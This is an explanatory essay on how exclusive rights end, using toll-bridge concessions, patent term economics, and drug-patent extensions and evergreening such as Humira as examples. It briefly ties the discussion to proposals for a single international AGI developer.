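# How exclusive technology rights end: fixed terms, renewal votes and condition triggers

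## What an expiry clause has to settle

An exclusive right is a legal power to do something that the law forbids to everyone else. Only the patent holder may make a patented machine, and no other station may use a licensed broadcaster's frequency. Governments have created such rights for centuries and have usually meant them to end. The expiry clause is the part of a grant, law or treaty that sets when and how the right ends. It may be only a sentence or two long, but small differences in its wording can lengthen or shorten a monopoly by years.

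### Why governments grant exclusive rights and why they end them

The most familiar reason for granting an exclusive right is to reward investment. Whoever builds a bridge or develops a machine spends the money first, and a rival who waits can often offer the same thing for less. A period without rivals lets the investor recover the money. RPI Europe's *Adam Smith on Monopolies and De-Monopolisation* quotes Smith defending temporary monopolies on this ground. He thought they were justified by the same principles as an inventor's monopoly of a new machine or an author's of a new book.

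Governments also sell exclusive rights because they need money. In 1637 colonial Massachusetts told its governor and treasurer to lease out the ferry between Boston and Charlestown for three years at £40 a year. In 1640 the colony gave the ferry to Harvard College, which drew the income until a bridge replaced the boats in 1786. The orders appear in the record of *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*, an 1837 U.S. Supreme Court case about that bridge and a competitor. The colony controlled a crossing that people needed and charged for the right to run it, though nobody had invented anything.

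A third reason is that a government may want very few people making something that can do great harm. England's Statute of Monopolies of 1624 cut back the Crown's power to grant monopolies but exempted the privileges for making gunpowder and saltpetre and for casting cannon, as the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright records. A secure supply of arms probably mattered there at least as much as safety did.

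These reasons imply different endings. An investor's claim weakens once the investor has had a fair return, and that date can at least be estimated. A treasury that depends on the revenue has a continuing reason to extend the right. If the right exists because of a danger, it should end when the danger has passed or when others can handle it safely, and that date can't be known in advance.

One reason to end an exclusive right is that a holder without rivals can charge more and has less need to improve. Another is that circumstances change, and a right that made sense when granted may make none twenty years later. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) traces how the founders of the United States debated time limits on laws in general. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force legislators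 to debate the army at least every two years and give the opposition a regular occasion to alarm the public. In the First Congress, James Madison wanted an end date on a customs law because he thought a revenue law of unlimited duration offended republican principles. Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block a repeal.

Gersen only partly agrees with Hamilton. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, and they may examine it less closely each time it comes up for renewal. If so, a series of short laws could keep a bad policy alive longer than one permanent law that they eventually repeal.

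The question now arises for artificial intelligence because some writers want to give one international body the sole right to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means roughly AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. These writers argue mainly from danger, the one ground for exclusive rights that supplies no natural end date. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose such a body with no term, renewal vote or expiry clause. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes the arrangement interim and sets 2045 as the latest date for a definitive one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses treaties that cap AI development rather than a sole developer, but the complaint that the mechanism for weakening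 or ending such an agreement "has received little attention" applies here too. Most of the experience with ending exclusive rights comes from other fields, and much of it concerns bridges.

### One bridge under three designs

Expiry clauses come in three basic designs. A fixed term ends the right automatically after a set period. Periodic renewal also sets a period, but someone has the power to grant another when it runs out. A condition trigger ends the right when a stated condition other than the date is met.

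Suppose a county wants a bridge and has no money to build one. It offers a company the sole right to carry traffic across the river for a toll, if the company will put up the £12 million. The company expects to clear £1.2 million a year after running costs, so (leaving interest aside) it should have its money back in ten years. The county's lawyer could write the end of this ten-year monopoly in any of these ways:

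> *Fixed term:* The company's sole right ends ten years after the bridge opens.

> *Periodic renewal:* The company's sole right ends ten years after the bridge opens, unless the county council votes before that day to renew it for ten more.

> *Condition trigger:* The company's sole right ends on the day its tolls, less running costs, reach £12 million.

If the traffic forecast is right and the council does not renew, the monopoly lasts ten years under every clause. But traffic forecasts are often wrong, so the table shows the year the monopoly ends, and what the company has cleared by then, for the expected traffic, a busy bridge and a quiet one. The last row adds a backstop, a calendar date on which the right ends even if the condition has not been met.

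| Expiry clause | £1.2m a year | £2m a year | £0.8m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Year 10, £12m | Year 10, £20m | Year 10, £8m |
| Periodic renewal, if the council renews once | Year 20, £24m | Year 20, £40m | Year 20, £16m |
| Condition trigger | Year 10, £12m | Year 6, £12m | Year 15, £12m |
| Condition trigger with a backstop at year 10 | Year 10, £12m | Year 6, £12m | Year 10, £8m |

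The fixed term leaves the company with the risk of low traffic. It does very well out of a busy bridge and loses £4 million on a quiet one. The condition trigger without a backstop moves that risk to the travellers, who go on paying until the company has recovered its costs, however long that takes. With the backstop, the monopoly ends when the condition is met or at year ten, whichever comes first.

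Massachusetts used this last form in 1828, when it chartered the Warren Bridge over the Charles River. The owners had to surrender the bridge to the state as soon as tolls had covered the cost of building and supporting it, and no later than six years after the first toll.

### Five choices in every clause

Whichever design the county picks, its lawyer has to make five choices. If the text leaves one out, a court or a minister will make it later.

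An expiry clause must first settle whether the right ends on a date or on a condition. A date is easy to check and lets everyone plan, while a condition can follow the purpose of the grant more closely but with some loss of certainty. Finke describes the same tension in AI treaties as one between accuracy and verifiability: the better a condition captures what the parties care about, the harder it generally is to tell whether it has been met.

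Even when a right expires at a set sum of money, the end date can be hard to predict. The *Severn Bridges Act 1992* let a private company build a second road bridge over the Severn estuary, between England and Wales, and collect the tolls on both bridges. The company's right ended after 30 years or once its toll income reached a target, whichever came first, or at any earlier time that its contract provided for. *For whom the bridge tolls*, by the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, gave "it depends" as its short answer to when the right would end.

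The date on which the condition would be met depended partly on negotiation, because the target was in the contract and not in the Act, so the government and the company could agree to change it. According to the UK Government's *Severn Bridges Act 1992 Account 2017-18* (2019), the target was about £977 million in 1989 prices until the two sides raised it to £996 million in 2002 to make up for a new tax on tolls. In 2012 they raised it again, to £1,029 million, to cover further tax changes and the cost of taking card payments. Each increase delayed the date on which the condition would be met.

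Next, the lawyer must provide for the case in which nobody decides anything. The right then ends under a default-expire rule and continues under a default-continue rule. The renewal clause above is default-expire. It would become default-continue if it said that the right continues for successive ten-year terms unless the council votes to end it. Suppose the council splits evenly, or an election takes up the months in which it meant to vote. The monopoly ends under the original wording, but the company gets ten more years under the reversed wording, even though the councillors and their opinions are the same. Gersen holds that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, and that the difference is large because getting anything through a legislature takes so much effort.

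The other designs also have defaults, though they are easier to miss. A fixed term expires by default, but a legislature can still extend it. Massachusetts gave the first Charles River bridge a 40-year term from its opening in 1786, then extended it to 70 years in 1792 because the state was about to allow another bridge upriver that might take some of the traffic. A condition trigger without a backstop behaves much more like a right that continues by default. If somebody has to declare that the condition has been met and nobody does, the holder keeps its exclusive right.

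The clause must also settle who decides, and by what majority. The county could leave the decision about the bridge to a simple majority of the council, to two-thirds of it, to an auditor or to a judge. The higher the required majority, the harder it is to change what happens by default if there is no vote. On the Severn, the Secretary of State decided. Once it appeared to the minister that the company had reached the target, the minister had to fix an end to the company's right within 120 days.

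The minister and the company disagreed about whether cuts in corporation tax counted as a benefit that should lower the target, and the dispute went to arbitration, which brought in a second decider. Meanwhile, they agreed to end the concession on 7 January 2018 to give everyone certainty. The minister won the arbitration that same month. Under the lower target, the company's right should have ended at the start of November 2017, about two months earlier. The company owed the government £18.2 million for the extra weeks and charged £8.5 million in costs against that sum. The concession overran even though the condition was set in pounds, the accounts were audited and the government reviewed the forecast every six months.

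Who has to prove the case is a separate question from who decides it. In the invented example of a condition trigger, the company keeps the toll records. If the county must show that the company has received its £12 million, the company gains by being slow and vague with its accounts. Requiring the company to show each year that it is still short gives it a reason to be prompt and clear. With renewal, either the holder must justify another term or its opponents must justify stopping. Thomas Tudor Tucker, a South Carolina congressman in the same debate as Madison and Gerry, put the whole burden on those who wanted permanence. In Gersen's account, Tucker thought a perpetual law was justified only if circumstances made it equally necessary now and on all future occasions.

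The burden also determines who loses when the text does not address an issue. The owners of the first Charles River bridge had a charter with decades still to run when Massachusetts allowed the Warren Bridge close beside it. The charter did not expressly rule out a competing bridge, but the owners argued that it implied a monopoly. According to a Harvard University page on the dispute, Chief Justice Roger Taney put the public interest first and let the new bridge operate. EBSCO's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* states the resulting rule that only the clear and explicit terms of a contract bind. The company kept its term and its tolls, but the competing bridge would soon be free to cross.

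Finally, the clause has to settle what survives the end of the exclusive right. When the county's monopoly ends, some people will still hold season tickets that run to December, and the company may have a second bridge half built. Unless the clause hands the first bridge to the county, the company may also expect to keep it and go on charging people to use it, now with competitors. An exclusive right over a product raises the same problem with existing licences and with stock already in the warehouse.

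The real bridge laws addressed some of these questions. The 1785 charter of the Charles River bridge gave the structure to the state at the end of the term but preserved Harvard's claim to yearly compensation for its lost ferry. The *Severn Bridges Act 1992* cancelled the prepaid vouchers that drivers held under the previous toll regime and allowed the minister to pay for unused ones. It also gave the state the power to charge tolls for up to 35 years, five years longer than the company's maximum, so the end of the company's right did not by itself make the crossing free. When the concession ended in January 2018, the government charged drivers a reduced rate under a separate order, rather than using that power, until 17 December.

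## Patents: one fixed term for every invention

Patents are the clearest example of a fixed term because the law sets the same maximum for every kind of invention, from cancer drugs to folding chairs.

### From two apprenticeships to twenty years

The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 exempted inventors, as well as gunpowder makers, from its ban on monopolies. The section headed *Proviso for future Patents for 14 Years or less, for new Inventions* let the Crown give the "true and first Inventor" the sole right to make a new product for up to fourteen years from the date of the grant. The exemption did not cover patents that harmed the state by "raisinge prices of Commodities at home". Read literally, this condition would exclude most valuable patents.

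The English patent term was fourteen years, the time it took to train two sets of apprentices, according to *Did TRIPS Spur Innovation?* (Abrams, 2009). The United States began with that term and later compromised on seventeen years, which the economist William Nordhaus, quoted by Abrams, equated to the time to train 2.43 apprentices.

The current twenty-year patent term comes from a trade deal, the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS), which emerged in 1994 from the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. TRIPS requires its members to protect patents for at least twenty years, so a member that wanted a shorter term could not simply legislate one.

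To comply, Congress changed the term of American patents from seventeen years after the date of grant to twenty years after the date of filing, for applications filed from 8 June 1995. An inventor whose application took one year to process now had nineteen years of protection, two more than before. If processing took five years, the inventor had fifteen, two fewer than before.

### Why the best term is finite

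Nordhaus's *The Optimal Life of a Patent* starts from the fact that information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. Without protection, an inventor may keep an invention secret or not develop it, but a patent makes buyers pay a monopolist's price. In a 1969 book, Nordhaus weighed these two effects to work out how long a patent should last, and most later work on the question builds on that model.

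Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate it in a simpler form. A firm has an idea for an invention and has to decide whether to develop it. It goes ahead if

> *p* × min(*T*, *L*) × π ≥ *c*

where *p* is the chance that the research succeeds, *T* is the patent term, *L* is the number of years before the invention becomes obsolete, π is the yearly profit under monopoly and *c* is the cost of the research. The firm earns that profit until the patent expires or the invention is obsolete, whichever comes first. After expiry, competition drives its profit to zero. (Interest drops out because Budish and colleagues assume that the yearly amounts grow at the same rate at which the firm discounts them.) A longer term raises the left-hand side, so more ideas pass the test.

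In a hypothetical industry, every invention works and stays useful for forty years. While the patent lasts, each invention is worth £1.5 million a year to society, including £1 million of profit for the patent holder. Once rivals can copy it, the price falls, more people buy it and its value rises to £2 million a year. The £0.5 million difference is the deadweight loss, which is the value people lose, and nobody else gains, when the monopoly price keeps them from buying. The industry has sixty ideas that would cost £10 million each to develop, thirty that would cost £20 million each and eight that would cost £30 million each.

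| Patent term | Inventions developed | Total value over forty years, after deadweight loss and research costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 60 | £3,900m |
| 20 years | 90 | £5,100m |
| 30 years | 98 | £4,930m |

Extending the patent term from ten years to twenty brings thirty more inventions, each worth £50 million after costs, for a gain of £1,500 million. It also keeps the original sixty at monopoly prices for another decade, which loses £300 million. Extending the term from twenty years to thirty brings only eight more inventions, worth £35 million each, for a gain of £280 million. It loses £450 million by keeping ninety inventions that firms would have developed anyway at monopoly prices for another decade. The best term is finite because there are eventually too few new inventions to gain from a longer term to make up for the loss on every invention still under patent.

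This result is easily reversed, though. If thirteen of the most expensive ideas, rather than eight, had needed a thirty-year patent, a thirty-year term would have been slightly better than a twenty-year term.

### How much of a monopoly's value a term captures

Real firms do discount future income, and this changes how much a longer patent is worth to them. A profit of π a year for ever, discounted at a rate *r*, is worth π/*r* today. The same profit for only *T* years is worth π(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the share of a perpetual monopoly's value that a patent of *T* years captures:

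> captured share = 1 − e^(−*rT*)

| Patent term | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 14 years | 34% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 years | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| 40 years | 70% | 86% | 98% |

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the fourteen-year term set in 1624 gives an inventor half the value of a perpetual monopoly. The first year of a patent provides 4.9 per cent of that perpetual value, and a twenty-first year would add 1.8 per cent. Making a twenty-year patent perpetual would raise its value by 58 per cent. The same change would more than double the patent's value at a discount rate of 3 per cent, but would add only 16 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent.

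The formula assumes constant profits, but most products eventually lose their customers to something better. A steady yearly risk of becoming obsolete adds to the discount rate, so a firm that discounts at 5 per cent and faces a 5 per cent yearly risk should use the 10 per cent column, where the later years of a patent matter much less.

Firms may also be less patient than the public. A pound in year twenty is worth about 14p today to a firm that discounts at 10 per cent, and about 55p to a government that discounts at 3 per cent. The firm therefore gives little weight to the patent's last years when it decides whether to do the research, but buyers still pay the monopoly price in those years. Other things being equal, this favours a shorter term.

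### Breadth, imitation and head starts

A government can adjust a patent's breadth as well as its length. Breadth is how different a rival product must be to avoid infringing the patent. In 1990 the economists Richard Gilbert and Carl Shapiro argued that a long, narrow patent can reward an inventor at less cost to buyers than a short, broad one.

To see why, suppose a narrower patent in the invented industry lets in close substitutes, and the holder has to halve its mark-up to compete. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the holder's yearly profit drops only from £1 million to £0.75 million, while the yearly deadweight loss drops from £0.5 million to £0.125 million. An inventor who needs £15 million can get it from fifteen years of the broad patent, with a total deadweight loss of £7.5 million, or from twenty years of the narrow one, with a total loss of £2.5 million.

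Paul Klemperer showed in the same year that a short, broad patent may be better if a narrow one would lead many buyers to settle for a substitute they like less. These buyers switch only to avoid the price of the patented product, and that is also a loss.

Rivals can also invent around a patent, and a longer term gives them more reason to do so. Abrams cites a review by the economist Nancy Gallini, which concludes that a longer term can therefore weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose a rival could design a legal imitation for £5 million and then earn £0.4 million a year until the patent expired. Under a ten-year patent the rival would earn only £4 million, so it waits, and the inventor collects £10 million. Under a twenty-year patent the rival would earn £8 million, so it enters at once. If the inventor's profit also falls to £0.4 million a year, the inventor earns £8 million in total,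 less than under the shorter patent.

Nordhaus assumed that inventions arrive at a fixed time, whatever the reward. Duffy, in *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term*, drops that assumption and finds that, up to a certain length, there is no trade-off because a longer patent gives the public both the invention and competition sooner. For example, a five-year patent might make a machine worth inventing in 2040, while a ten-year patent might make it worth inventing in 2032. The longer patent would then expire in 2042 and the shorter one in 2045. Beyond that length, extra years delay expiry.

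Some inventors would do well even without a patent. Scherer (2014) points out in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* that Nordhaus's theory virtually ignores the advantages of being first to market. A firm that signs up customers before copies exist may keep many of them afterwards, and it then needs fewer years of legal protection to recover its costs.

### Why one term cannot fit every invention

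A single patent term affects some industries much more than others. Budish and colleagues conclude that the best term is longer if research responds strongly to patents and the additional inventions are especially valuable to the public, and shorter if firms would have done most of the research anyway. If software is much more likely than drugs to appear without patents, drugs should have the longer term. They cite a 1986 survey by Edwin Mansfield that asked firms how many of their inventions they would not have developed without patents. The answers suggested a longer term for pharmaceuticals than for electrical equipment.

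One remedy is to set the term separately for each invention. *A Word on Optimal Patent Life* (Arditti, 1966) proposed a term just long enough to give the inventor enough return to make the project worth starting. This resembles the toll bridge whose monopoly ends when the company has its money back, except that the patent office would have to estimate the return in advance.

Setting a separate term for each invention would be a discouragingly large task. Inventors filed 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, according to *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Many inventors file for the same invention in several countries, but WIPO's *Patents highlights* still puts the number of distinct inventions at 2.17 million for 2022. Even the Severn crossing, which involved only one company, needed an arbitrator.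 A uniform term is the wrong length for most inventions, but everyone knows in advance when it will end.

### Renewal fees

In most countries, how long a patent lasts also depends on its holder, who must pay fees to keep it in force. If the holder stops paying, the patent lapses. European countries charge every year, as Abrams explains. The United States introduced the fees only in 1982, collects them three times over a patent's life and tends to charge less.

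The economic case for renewal fees is that patent holders know far more than the patent office about what their inventions are worth. Suppose the fee is £100 in the first year and rises by £100 a year, reaching £2,000 in year twenty. The owner of a patent that earns £1,250 a year will keep it through year twelve and then let it lapse, because the next fee is £1,300, while the owner of one that earns £50,000 a year will keep it for all twenty years. The less valuable invention becomes free for anyone to use eight years early, without an official having to value it.

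Renewal fees work best if the inventions that earn the most also cost the most to develop, because the longest patents then go to the inventors who need them. But the most profitable inventions are often not the most expensive to develop, and the owner of one that cost little may still earn enough to pay every fee. Fees of a few thousand pounds also won't persuade an owner to give up the patent on a drug that earns £100 million a year, and a long monopoly costs buyers the most on drugs like this.

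Many inventions become obsolete well before their patents expire (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*), but drugs usually do not. Renewal fees probably do more to end forgotten patents, which can still obstruct other inventors, than to shorten the monopolies that matter most.

A patent with renewal fees expires unless it is renewed, like the county's bridge monopoly in the earlier example. The county council could refuse another term, but the patent office must accept the holder's payment. The holder alone decides, for purely private reasons, whether the patent continues, and the public's only protection is the twenty-year limit.

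### Whether a longer term brings more research

Whether twenty years is too long depends heavily on how much more research firms do when the term is longer. Budish and colleagues judged in 2016 that nearly half a century of work had produced "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on this. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to draw conclusions about inventions that were scientifically possible but that nobody developed, since the patent would have been too short.

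Budish and colleagues review three studies of changes in patent law: one of Japanese firms after reforms in 1988, one of new pharmaceutical patent laws in 26 countries, and one of major changes in patent policy in 60 countries over 150 years. None found a measurable rise in research by domestic firms. These results are weaker evidence against patents than they seem, because a firm develops a drug for the whole world, and three more years of protection in one small country may hardly change what it expects to earn. The studies can't show what would happen if every large economy lengthened its term at once.

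Abrams studied the American reform of 1995, which switched the patent term to twenty years from filing. Because the patent office processed some kinds of technology faster than others, the switch lengthened protection more in some fields than in others. If longer patents encourage invention, the number of patents should have risen most in the fields that gained the most time. Abrams compared monthly patents in each field before and after the reform, counting only applications that the office later granted. The preferred version gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, which is a rough sign of their worth. On this measure, an additional 114 days of protection was associated with about seven more patents a month in a field, against an average of 34. That is a rise of 21 per cent, which Budish and colleagues calculate is equivalent to 66 per cent for a full extra year.

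This is implausibly large, as Abrams acknowledges, since 114 days is less than 2 per cent of seventeen years. A rush to file may explain part of it. Anyone who applied before 8 June 1995 got whichever term turned out longer, so inventors in slow-moving fields had good reason to apply early. Applications in those fields would then dip after the reform, making the fields that gained most look better by comparison. Abrams left out the weeks closest to the change to limit this problem, but the rush may also have brought forward applications that would otherwise have been filed after those weeks. The citation-weighted result was also no longer statistically significant when the comparison covered much more than half a year around the reform.

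Even a perfect count of patents would not measure research, because a longer term also makes it more attractive for firms to patent things they have already invented. Congress passed the law only six months before it took effect, so in most fields a firm that began new research in response would have had nothing to patent by the following summer. Abrams probably measured mostly a change in when and what people filed.

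The response also varied widely between industries. In *Who Cares About Patents?*, Sukhatme and Cramer (2019) studied how applicants reacted to the same reform, and their results fit the common view that patent length matters in pharmaceuticals. An average across all industries may therefore be a poor guide to any one of them.

The 2015 study by Budish, Roin and Williams uses differences in the length of cancer trials rather than changes in the law. Drug companies almost always file for a patent before they begin testing a drug on patients, so every year of testing uses up a year of the twenty-year term. Regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes longest to show in patients who would live for years without it. A trial of a drug for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while a trial of a treatment for prostate cancer caught early took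 eighteen. If the patent term had started with each trial, the first treatment would have reached the market with seventeen years of protection left and the second with two. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, those periods are worth 57 per cent and about 10 per cent of a perpetual monopoly starting at launch. A private firm paid for the three-year trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the other.

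The same pattern appears in the study's data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where about 10 per cent of patients survived for five years. Just over 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, where the survival rate was about 70 per cent. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific openings, so Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. For these blood cancers, regulators accept changes in blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so a trial can be short even if patients live for a long time. Among blood cancers, higher survival did not go with fewer trials. At low survival rates, where trials are short for any cancer, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, whereas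 blood cancers would have had more if they were just easier to study.

But short trials are also better for society, because patients get the drug sooner. The study compared companies with public funders to see whether companies avoid long projects more than they should. When a cancer's five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, publicly funded trials were 8.6 per cent fewer, and privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 per cent. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than twenty years, and public money paid for essentially all of them.

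This is better evidence than anything from changes in patent law, but it doesn't isolate the effect of patents. Managers who care too much about the next few years would also avoid slow projects, whatever the patent rules, and the study cannot separate the two causes. Budish and colleagues calculated that if patents fully explained the cancer results, an extra year of protection would raise research investment by between 7 and 24 per cent. They call that assumption very strong, and the true figure is lower to the extent that managers' impatience also contributes.

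The study has clearer implications for when the term should start. If it started when a product reached the market, slow development would no longer reduce protection. The United States already gives certain biological drugs twelve years of exclusivity from approval, and some holders of drug patents can recover part of the time spent on trials. In the study's model, the best policy goes further and gives the slowest inventions the most years of protection after launch. A firm will take on a very slow project only if the product promises to be unusually valuable, so the projects that a longer term would add are especially worth having. But if impatient managers are the main problem, starting the term later would do little. Public research money and faster ways of testing drugs would help in either case.

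## Drug patents and copyright: how holders lengthen a fixed term

A holder that still earns money from its exclusive right has a reason to seek more time before the fixed term runs out. It can ask the legislature for a special act, obtain further rights over the same product, or join other holders in asking for a longer term for all holders.

### An act of Parliament for one engine

In January 1769 the Scottish inventor James Watt patented a way to make steam engines work better by condensing the steam in a separate container. Under the fourteen-year limit set in 1624, the patent would have expired in 1783. There was little production until 1775, according to Mises Daily, which is hostile to the patent. That year Watt and his business partner, the rich industrialist Matthew Boulton, secured an act of Parliament that extended the patent to 1800. The statesman Edmund Burke spoke against the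 extension in the name of economic freedom.

The act extended the time left on Watt's patent from eight years to twenty-five. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, this raised the value of his remaining rights from 33 to 71 per cent of the value of a perpetual monopoly. His case for more time resembled the one drug companies make today, since six years of the term had passed before he had much to sell. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Watt Steam Engine*, Boulton and Watt made and sold almost 500 engines before the patent ran out.

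Historians disagree about how the longer term affected other people's engines. Critics have long used Watt's patent as the standard example of a patent that blocked later improvements, and some blame it for delaying industrialisation. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, rejects the charge. New archival evidence shows that the partners were reluctant to go to court and were ultimately willing to license the condenser. Bottomley considers the patent an almost ideal illustration of how patents help to get a technology developed and sold.

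The licences weaken the claim that nobody else could use the condenser, but they don't show how many improvements engineers put off because they would have had to pay to use it. The extension may have brought Watt's engine into use sooner and also delayed the next one.

### Giving back the years lost to drug trials

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 set a general rule for extending US drug patents. Since 1962 drug companies had needed clinical trials to prove that a new drug worked, and they complained that the trials used up their patent terms (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025, *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*).

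Makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies, complained instead that to copy one of the newer drugs they had to file a full application, as if it were a new invention. Because the cost of repeating the clinical trials kept rivals out, more than 100 drugs reportedly had no generic competitor even after their patents expired.

The Act gave something to each side. A generic company now has to show only that its product has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. The original company can extend one patent per drug to recover part of the time that it spent before approval:

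> years added = half the testing time + all of the review time

The extension cannot exceed five years, and the extended patent cannot run for more than fourteen years after approval. Suppose three companies each apply for a drug patent and start testing three years later, with the patent already granted. Testing takes five years for the first drug, seven for the second and ten for the third, and the regulator's review then takes one more year for each.

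| Testing time | Patent left at approval | Formula gives | Years added | Protection after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11 years | 3.5 years | 3 (fourteen-year cap) | 14 years |
| 7 years | 9 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 | 13.5 years |
| 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 5 (five-year cap) | 11 years |

The extension narrows the gap between the quickest drug and the slowest from five years to three. Hemphill and Sampat find the same pattern in real drugs, where longer trials still go with a shorter period before the first generic. Budish and colleagues identified this problem in cancer research. Of 826 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2020, 571 received an extension, averaging about three years. One of the caps shortened the extension in more than half of those cases.

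A rival can work out this extension from the statute and a few dates, so the end of the patent remains fairly predictable. The end of protection is much harder to predict when a company has several patents on one drug.

### More patents on the same drug

A drug's primary patent covers its active ingredient. Secondary patents cover, for example, a different formulation, a chemical variant or a method of treating a particular disease. Companies file for them later, on average seven years before approval compared with twelve for primary patents, so they usually expire later too. Evergreening, which the industry prefers to call life-cycle management, means obtaining further patents or exclusivities on an existing product to delay competition.

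The median number of patents listed for a newly approved drug in the United States rose from one in 1985–1987 to seven in 2012–2014. Additional patents can extend a drug's protection by years. The review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* reports a 2012 study by Amy Kapczynski and colleagues, in which independent patents on formulations added an average of 6.5 years of patent life and those on methods of use added 7.4 years.

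A patent on a new tablet can delay copies of the old one, even though in principle it does not prevent them. The original company lists its patents in the Orange Book, a public register that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps. The FDA does not check whether the listed patents cover the drug. A generic company that wants to enter before a listed patent expires can declare that the patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it. If the original company sues promptly, the FDA must withhold approval for up to thirty months while the case continues, even if the patent eventually proves worthless.

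Hemphill and Sampat calculate the cost of delaying generics for a drug with sales of $1 billion a year. If generics would take 80 per cent of those sales at a 40 per cent discount, one more year without them costs buyers $320 million, far more than almost any lawsuit costs.

A company can also change the product itself. Teva sold glatiramer, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, as a daily injection and then introduced a more convenient version that patients inject three times a week. In *The $5 Billion Hop*, Patel and Kesselheim (2022) describe how Teva used a price increase to move patients to the new version, and estimate that this cost those who pay for drugs billions of dollars. American pharmacists can usually replace a brand-name drug with an equivalent generic, but if patients have already moved to a new version, few prescriptions for the old one remain to be filled with a generic.

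Generic glatiramer arrived in June 2015, thirteen months after the key patent expired, according to *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs*. The other three drugs in the study kept exclusivity for an extra seven to nine months. These delays are short compared with a twenty-year patent term, but glatiramer had $3.1 billion in sales in the year before generics arrived.

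### Humira

The delay was much longer for the arthritis drug Humira. According to Easterbrook's (2022) federal appeals court ruling in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. AbbVie Inc*, AbbVie's basic US patent expired at the end of 2016, but the company had obtained 132 more, on details such as how to manufacture or administer the drug. The last of them expires in 2034.

Humira is a biologic, a drug that comes from living cells, and Hatch-Waxman does not cover it. A separate law gives biologics twelve years of exclusivity. It lets a competitor with an approved copy start selling during a patent dispute, but the competitor may have to pay damages if it loses. AbbVie's competitors all settled rather than take that risk, and AbbVie let them sell in Europe from October 2018 and in the United States from various dates in 2023. American buyers therefore waited six years after the basic patent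 expired, and more than four years longer than Europeans.

Baltimore and several benefit plans that had paid for Humira sued AbbVie under competition law. They argued that AbbVie had assembled too many weak patents, and that letting rivals into Europe early was a disguised payment to keep them out of the United States. The court rejected both arguments. Judge Easterbrook asked why a company that had made 132 inventions could not hold 132 patents. The Patent Office had agreed to re-examine five of them; it found three invalid, and AbbVie withdrew the other two. The office declined to review thirteen others because it judged them solid enough, and nobody had asked it to review many of the rest.

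The gap between the European and American dates is also weaker evidence against AbbVie than it looks, because by October 2018 AbbVie claimed patent rights in Europe for only three of the nine conditions that Humira treats, so some competition was coming there anyway. But the ruling does not show that the later American patents justified six years of monopoly, because the settlements ended the lawsuits that would have tested them.

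### How much later competition begins

Feldman (2018), in *May your drug price be evergreen*, examined whether cases like this are typical. Feldman's team recorded by hand every patent or exclusivity that companies added to the Orange Book from 2005 to 2015, leaving out corrections and ambiguous entries. The study does not cover biologics such as Humira. For the best-selling drugs, the team also checked whether any addition expired later than all of the drug's original protections.

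Of the 3,372 drugs on the market in those years, 39 per cent gained a patent, an exclusivity or some other relevant addition. Of the drugs with new patents, 78 per cent were already on sale. Among 106 best-sellers, more than 70 per cent had their last expiry date pushed back at least once, and about half more than once. The number of drugs that gained a patent rose from 166 in 2005 to 300 in 2015.

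A later expiry date in the register makes no difference, however, if a competitor defeats the patent or designs around it. Hemphill and Sampat therefore measured the time from a drug's approval to the approval of its first generic, known as the effective market life. For drugs whose first generic came between 2000 and 2023, the last listed patent expired 17.5 years after approval on average, but the first generic came after 13.0 years. The effective market life has generally stayed between twelve and fourteen years since 2000, even though the number of patents has grown.

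Other studies found similar averages. An earlier study by Hemphill and Sampat, summarised in Written Description's *Hemphill Sampat on Pharma Market Life* (2011), covered 125 drugs and found an average of 12.2 years. In *Pharmaceutical "Nominal Patent Life" Versus "Effective Patent Life," Revisited*, Morris and Kresh (2024) found an average of 13.35 years for more than one hundred of the top-selling drugs of 2012, and no significant correlation between a drug's number of patents and its effective life.

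The average length of protection has held steady largely because generic companies challenge the weaker patents. The Hatch-Waxman Act gives the first challenger up to 180 days as the only generic on the market, which can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a very successful drug. In cases that reach a judgment, the original company wins 92 per cent of the time on primary patents but only 32 per cent on secondary ones. About 65 per cent of secondary patents were still in force when the first generic won approval, compared with 24 per cent of primary patents. Hemphill and Sampat (2012), in *Evergreening, patent challenges, and effective market life in pharmaceuticals*, conclude that challenges preserve the historical length of protection rather than shorten it.

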